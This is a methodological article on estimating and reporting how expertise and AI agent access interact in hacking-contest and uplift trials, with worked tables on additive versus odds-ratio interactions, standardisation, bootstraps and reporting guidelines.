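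Accounts of the contest also disagree about speed. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster across all solving teams and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security says they were marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports the speed figures as numbers of tasks completed. The original figures are median times among teams that solved each challenge, so, like RAND's, they compare only those who succeeded.

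### The university contest

Tang and colleagues offered all 41 people in their study an AI assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models, so uplift can't be calculated because there is no group without AI. They also tested 12 agents on the same 17 challenges, running four agent programs with three Claude models each. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. The best agent solved 12 challenges in about four hours of running time and would have come second among the human teams.

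The paper reports that 51.2% of human teams and 75% of agents solved a cryptography challenge, and that 44.2% of human teams and about 92% of agents solved a logic challenge. The human percentages fit a total of 43 teams, more than the study's 41 participants could form, so they must include contestants outside the study, who may or may not have used AI.

The agents' lead is larger on the logic challenge on both scales, at 47 percentage points compared with 24 and an odds ratio of 13.9 compared with 2.9. But the agents' 92% success rate on that challenge represents only 11 of 12 agents. With one more failure, the odds ratio would drop to 6.3, and with one more success it would be infinite, while the lead in percentage points would change by only about 8. The 12 agents also include several built on a weak model, so their success rate depends on which agents were included.

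The paper mixes up scales in some of its comparisons. It gives the agents' lead on the logic challenge as 51.16 points, which doesn't match its rates. It also says that agents beat humans by 55.62 points on a group of five miscellaneous challenges. The agents' average success rate there was 28%, so they can't have led by more than 28 points, and the 55.62 may be a relative increase. The paper also defines a "binary odds ratio" but explains it as a simple percentage.

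The study contains part of another two-by-two comparison, between knowledge of hacking and experience with AI. About 15% of people with neither completed more than one challenge, compared with 91% of those with only AI experience and one of the three (33%) with only hacking knowledge. The paper says that people with both generally scored highest but doesn't give the percentage who completed more than one challenge. If the two effects added, that percentage would be 33 + 91 − 15 = 109%. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the additive interaction would have to be negative. But if that one person with only hacking knowledge had not completed a second challenge, the additive prediction would be 76%, and the interaction could have either sign.

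### Adding a human to the agent

Tang and colleagues also asked the developers of the best agent to work with it on the five challenges it had failed. The team solved two, which raised the total from 12 to 14 of 17 and put the team in first place. The gain is 12 percentage points, with an odds ratio of 1.9.

One of the two involved a program that needed a graphical display, which the agent's environment lacked. The agent used its whole budget trying to run it. A human with reverse-engineering experience told the agent to analyse the code without running it, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested examining more of the code. The agent then worked out the flag.

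This is good evidence that a little human guidance can free an agent that is stuck, but poor evidence for the size of the benefit. The team kept the agent's 12 earlier successes and revisited only its failures, so its total could not fall, even if a human would have misdirected the agent on a challenge it could otherwise solve. The developers did not try the five challenges without the agent, so there is no result for humans alone. The agent also did not get another attempt at them without help, so part of the team's gain might come from the extra attempt.

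### A complete table, but for agents

The same paper has all four cells for a different pair of factors: the agent program and the model it runs on. These are the results for the strongest and weakest programs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the less capable Claude Haiku 3.5:

| | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 of 17 | 3 of 17 | 12 points | 3.4 |
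| Proprietary agent | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 53 points | 11.2 |

The interaction is positive on all three scales, at +41 points (additive), 3.3 (odds ratio) and 1.3 (risk ratio). Picking the strongest and weakest programs exaggerates the effect, but the interaction is also positive for a less extreme pair, Claude Code and an agent from New York University, at +24 points (additive) and 2.6 (odds ratio). Tang and colleagues conclude that good software can't make up for a weak model, and here that conclusion doesn't depend on the scale.

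The result is more certain on the additive scale than on the odds-ratio scale. If the 17 challenges were a random sample and the four results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about +6 to +77 points for the additive interaction and from about 0.2 to 58 for the odds-ratio interaction. The odds-ratio interval is so wide mostly because the Cybench agent solved only one challenge with Haiku 3.5.

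## How should a trial estimate and report both scales?

Anyone can calculate both interactions by hand from the number of attempts and successes in each of the four cells. Most researchers instead use a regression model to allow for differences between participants and between targets. The model's output usually includes one number labelled "interaction", whose meaning depends on the type of model.

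### What the product term measures

Let "expert" be 1 for experts and 0 for novices, and let "agent" be 1 for people with the agent and 0 for people without it. The product of the two is 1 only for experts with the agent. A linear model of the success probability is

p = a + b × expert + c × agent + d × (expert × agent).

A logistic model has the same right-hand side, but it predicts the log-odds of success. For the four-cell example, the two models give these coefficients:

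| Coefficient | Linear model | Logistic model | Logistic coefficient as odds or a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (novice without agent) | 5% | −2.94 | odds of 0.053 |
| b (expertise) | +15 points | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| c (agent) | +20 points | 1.85 | 6.33 |
| d (product term) | +10 points | −0.46 | 0.63 |

The linear and logistic models both reproduce the four success rates exactly. The product term is the additive interaction in the linear model and the logarithm of the odds-ratio interaction in the logistic model. Testing whether the logistic product term differs from zero is therefore a test of the odds-ratio interaction, and it can't show whether there is an additive one.

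Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warned economists that the interaction in probabilities can have the opposite sign to the product term, and that standard software doesn't calculate the interaction's statistical significance. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, add that this interaction can differ from zero when the product term is exactly zero, and that its sign can vary between participants in the same study. Their review of 72 economics articles found none that interpreted the product term correctly. Mize found that 50 of 53 articles in a leading sociology journal relied on the product term alone. McCabe, Halvorson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Interaction Effects in Generalized Linear Models of Nonlinear Probabilities and Counts*, make the same criticism of psychology.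 *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of 52 medical trials, reports the problem in medicine too.

Part of this criticism rests on the assumption that everyone wants an answer in percentage points. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, objects that this assumption is what is in dispute. The success rate that counts as no interaction depends on the statistical model, as in the four-cell example. He is right that the logistic product term is a valid test, but it tests for interaction on the odds-ratio scale, so it is a mistake to describe its result as an interaction in percentage points.

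Switching to a linear model doesn't fully solve the problem either, and the blog Data Colada argues that it only hides it. A linear model of just the four cells gives the correct additive interaction, but adding other variables can lead to the impossible predictions mentioned earlier.

### From a logistic model to percentage points

Researchers can keep the logistic model and convert its predictions into an additive interaction:

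1. Fit the model with expertise, the agent, their product and any other characteristics recorded before the trial.
2. Predict each participant's chance of success four times: as a novice and as an expert, with and without the agent. Leave the participant's other characteristics unchanged.
3. Average each of the four predictions over all participants.
4. Calculate p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 from the four averages.
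5. Draw a new sample of participants at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and redo steps 1 to 4. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

Steps 2 and 3 are called regression standardisation, and step 5 is a bootstrap. *Inverse probability of treatment weighting with generalized linear outcome models (2023)* notes that standardisation works even when the model includes interactions.

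Suppose half the participants have used agents before, and that this experience multiplies their odds of success by 4 in every condition. If people without the experience have the success rates of the four-cell example, the predictions are:

| | Novice | Expert | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Additive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used an agent | 5% | 20% | 25% | 50% | +10 points |
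| Has used agents | 17.4% | 50% | 57.1% | 80% | −9.8 points |
| Average | 11.2% | 35% | 41.1% | 65% | +0.1 points |

The logistic product term is −0.46 for both groups of participants, but the additive interaction is positive for one group and negative for the other. Its average across the groups is close to zero, so it would be worth reporting each group's value too.

Step 2 estimates how a novice would have done if they had been an expert with the same experience of agents. This measures interaction in VanderWeele's strict sense, and the estimate is reliable only if the model includes everything that affects success and differs between novices and experts. A researcher who only wants to know which group gains more can predict each person's success with and without the agent at their actual skill level, then average the gains of novices and experts separately.

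The two approaches can give different answers. If a quarter of the novices and three quarters of the experts had used agents before, the average gain would be 24.9 points for novices and 30 for experts, a difference of +5.1 points. Standardising over everybody would still give +0.1. The +5.1 describes the groups as they are, and nearly all of it comes from the groups' different levels of experience with agents.

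The bootstrap has to resample people, not attempts, because attempts by the same person tend to have similar results. If 40 people make ten attempts each and the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.3, their 400 attempts contain about as much information as 108 independent ones. Resampling attempts would make the interval roughly half as wide as it should be. Resampling people only shows how much the result might vary with other people on the same targets. To generalise to other targets, researchers need many targets and have to resample those as well.

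### How uncertain are the two interactions?

With 40 people per cell and one attempt each, the four-cell example would have 2, 8, 10 and 20 successes. The standard error of the additive interaction is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) ÷ 40 over the four cells, or 12.7 points. The estimate is +10 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −15 to +35 points.

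For the odds-ratio interaction, the calculation uses logarithms. The standard error is the square root of the sum of one divided by each count of successes and failures:

√(1/2 + 1/38 + 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/10 + 1/30 + 1/20 + 1/20) = 0.957.

Converted back from logarithms, the interval around 0.63 runs from about 0.10 to 4.1. The first term under the square root, which comes from the two novices who succeeded without the agent, makes up more than half of the sum. If only one had succeeded, the odds-ratio interaction would be 0.31, and if three had, it would be 0.97. The additive interaction would change much less, to +7.5 points with one success or +12.5 points with three.

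The trial has not established the sign of either interaction, because the additive interval includes zero and the odds-ratio interval includes 1. Reporting that it found synergy on one scale and antagonism on the other would therefore be a mistake. The two estimates are also not separate pieces of evidence, since both come from the same four counts. The interval calculated earlier for experts with the agent runs from 35% to 65%. If the other three rates are correct, both interactions are negative at 35% and positive at 65%. Even if the example's rates were exactly true, only about half of trials this size would give estimates with opposite signs.

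A trial would show a conflict between the two scales only if the whole additive interval were above zero and the whole odds-ratio interval were below 1. If the observed rates stayed the same, that would take about 670 people per cell.

The sample sizes needed for a reasonable chance of detecting each effect in the four-cell example are also very different:

| Effect to detect | People per cell for an 80% chance |
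|---|---|
| Agent's effect on experts (+30 points) | 36 |
| Agent's effect on novices (+20 points) | 46 |
| Additive interaction (+10 points) | about 510 |
| Odds-ratio interaction (0.63) | about 1,360 |

Detecting the additive interaction would take about 2,000 people, while RAND's trial had 157. A trial would need fewer people if each attacked one target with the agent and a similar one without it, because everybody would then contribute to two cells. About 740 people would be enough if the correlation between a person's two results were 0.3. The order of the sessions should be random, since people may learn from the first. VanderWeele and Knol note that tests for additive interaction are sometimes more powerful than tests on a ratio scale, as they are here.

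### Relative excess risk when success is common

The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is the additive interaction divided by p00, and it equals 2 in the four-cell example. Software often calculates it from a logistic model, using odds ratios in place of the risk ratios in the formula. In the example, the odds ratios are 4.75 for experts without the agent, 6.33 for novices with it and 19 for experts with it, so the result is 19 − 4.75 − 6.33 + 1 = 8.9, more than four times the correct value. Odds ratios approximate risk ratios poorly here because success is common, as in the earlier easy-target example. VanderWeele and Knol suggest using a risk-ratio model in such cases.

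The attributable proportion is the share of the doubly exposed group's success rate that is due to the interaction. For experts with the agent, it is 10 of the 50 percentage points, or 20%. Calculating it from odds ratios would give 47%.

Even the correct RERI can be misleading in a small trial. If only one novice working alone had succeeded instead of two, the additive interaction would fall from +10 to +7.5 points, but the RERI would rise from 2 to 3 because its denominator would halve. Researchers who have measured all four success rates can report the additive interaction directly and have little need for the RERI.

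### Why odds ratios change when difficulty is averaged over

Suppose an agent raises experts' success rate from 50% to 90% on easy targets and from 10% to 50% on hard ones. If half the targets are of each kind, the overall rate rises from 30% to 70%:

| Targets | Without agent | With agent | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
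| All | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The overall odds ratio is lower than the odds ratio on either kind of target. This is the non-collapsibility described earlier, which arises because averaging probabilities is different from averaging log-odds. Without the agent, the average log-odds correspond to a 25% success rate, but the average success rate is 30%. With the agent, the corresponding figures are 75% and 70%. Averaging the probabilities brings both rates closer to 50%, and therefore closer to each other, so the odds ratio between them is smaller.

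*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models (2022)* shows that the overall odds ratio moves closer to 1 as the groups' starting rates move further apart, even without confounding. According to *Making apples from oranges*, the odds ratio also changes when researchers adjust for any variable that predicts the outcome, even in a perfect randomised trial of unlimited size. Two hacking trials could therefore get identical results but report different odds ratios because only one adjusted for the difficulty of the targets. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that risk ratios don't have this problem.

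Averaging can also create an odds-ratio interaction. Suppose the figures above are for experts, and expertise and the agent each multiply the odds of success by 9 on every target:

| Targets | Novice | Expert | Novice with agent | Expert with agent | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Hard | 1.2% | 10% | 10% | 50% | +31.2 points | 1 |
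| All | 5.6% | 30% | 30% | 70% | +15.6 points | 0.76 |

There is no odds-ratio interaction on either kind of target, but there is one overall. As in the four-cell example, the overall rates have a positive additive interaction and an odds-ratio interaction below 1. A mixture of easy and hard targets could therefore produce part of an apparent negative synergy. The overall additive interaction is the average of 0 and +31.2, so it doesn't show the large difference between the two kinds of target.

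### Models with participant and task effects

When each person attempts several targets, researchers often use a logistic model that gives every participant and every target its own adjustment in log-odds. This model accounts for repeated attempts by the same people, and its odds ratios describe the agent's effect for a given person on a given target. In the example above, it would estimate an agent odds ratio of 9, while a model without target effects would estimate 7.2 for novices and 5.4 for experts. Both sets of estimates are correct, but they measure different effects, so a paper should state which adjustments its odds ratios include.

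The correct way to get percentage points from such a model is to predict the success rate for each participant on each target and then average, as in steps 2 and 3. Some researchers instead set the participant and target adjustments to zero, which predicts success for an average person on an average target. For the experts above, that would give a rise from 25% to 75%, or 50 points, although the agent adds 40 points on every target.

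The choice of targets still matters after this correction. If 80% of the targets in the example were easy, the additive interaction would be +6.2 points instead of +15.6. A trial meant to inform decisions about real networks should therefore explain why its mix of targets resembles theirs, or report results for each kind of target so that readers can apply their own mix.

### A reporting table for hacking trials

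The table below adapts Knol and VanderWeele's recommended table for epidemiology to a hacking trial. It uses the four-cell example with 40 people per cell and shows 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Without agent | With agent | Agent's effect in points | Agent's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2 of 40 (5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | +20 (5 to 35) | 6.3 (1.3 to 31) |
| Experts | 8 of 40 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | +30 (10 to 50) | 4.0 (1.5 to 11) |
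| Expertise's effect in points | +15 (1 to 29) | +25 (5 to 45) | **Additive interaction: +10 (−15 to +35)** | |
| Expertise's odds ratio | 4.8 (0.9 to 24) | 3.0 (1.2 to 7.7) | | **Odds-ratio interaction: 0.63 (0.10 to 4.1)** |

The counts matter most because readers can calculate any other measure from them. VanderWeele and Knol criticise papers that give only the effect within each group. A hacking trial that reported only risk ratios of 5 for novices and 2.5 for experts would not show that novices with the agent did slightly better than experts without it.

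The table also shows why comparing significance between groups is a poor test of interaction. The estimated odds ratio for expertise is smaller with the agent (3.0) than without it (4.8), but only the interval with the agent excludes 1. Someone who compared only significance would conclude that expertise matters more when people have the agent.

In a note under the table, researchers should state which characteristics they adjusted for, whether they assigned access to the agent at random, and whether they are claiming interaction in the strict sense or only effect modification. For trials with repeated attempts, they should report both the number of people and the number of attempts in each cell.

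### Cells with no successes

On hard targets, a cell may contain no successes. If none of the 40 novices without the agent had succeeded, the additive interaction would be +5 points. The agent's odds ratio among novices would be infinite, so the odds-ratio interaction would be zero no matter how large the agent's effect on experts was.

The correction mentioned earlier, which adds half a success and half a failure to every cell, gives an odds-ratio interaction of 0.14, with an interval from about 0.007 to 2.9. Adding a tenth instead of a half would give 0.03, so the estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. This problem differs from the missing fourth cell in trials of a human, an agent and a team, because here 40 people tried and their true success rate could be as high as about 9%.

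When a cell has no successes, the usual formula and a simple bootstrap both make the interval for the additive interaction too narrow. The formula gives that cell zero variance, and so does the bootstrap, because resampling 40 failures always produces 40 failures. Researchers should use a method that allows for a true rate above zero, and should show the zero in the table rather than a corrected figure. The bootstrap can also fail for odds ratios when successes are rare. With two successes among 40 novices, about 13% of the resamples would contain none.

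### Choosing the primary scale in advance

Researchers who calculate both interactions could emphasise whichever looks more interesting, so they should name a primary scale before they see the results. The reason for the choice should come from the question the trial is meant to answer. For a decision about whom to give an agent to, the protocol might state:

> The primary measure is the additive interaction in the probability of capturing the final flag in one eight-hour attempt, because the decision depends on how many extra intrusions each group would achieve. The odds-ratio interaction is secondary.

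A trial designed to predict results on harder networks might reasonably make the odds-ratio interaction its primary measure. Whichever scale is primary, the protocol should also fix the definition of an expert, the targets, the number of tries, the agent's computing budget and the characteristics included in the statistical model, since changing any of these can change the interaction.

The closest official guidance is an extension of the CONSORT reporting guideline for factorial trials, which randomly assign two or more treatments to the same participants. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023) developed it through a survey of 104 panellists from 14 countries and a consensus meeting, and published it in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*. Under the extension, researchers should state whether they expect an interaction, how they evaluated it and on what scale, and report its size and precision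 for each primary outcome. They should also report outcome data for every treatment group and, as CONSORT already advises, both absolute and relative effects.

Most hacking trials fall outside this guideline because they can't randomly assign expertise. The guideline would fully apply to a trial that randomly assigned both an agent and a training course. But its reporting advice is just as useful when one factor is skill, and published hacking studies would be much easier to compare if they had followed it.

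Kahan and colleagues also warn against using an interaction test to decide how to analyse the trial. A researcher might plan to report a single effect for everybody unless the interaction is statistically significant. In the four-cell example with 40 people per cell, the additive interaction would not be significant about 88% of the time. The researcher would then usually report an average gain of about 25 points, even though the true gains are 20 for novices and 30 for experts. That average would also depend on who signed up. With three novices for every expert, it would be 22.5 points.
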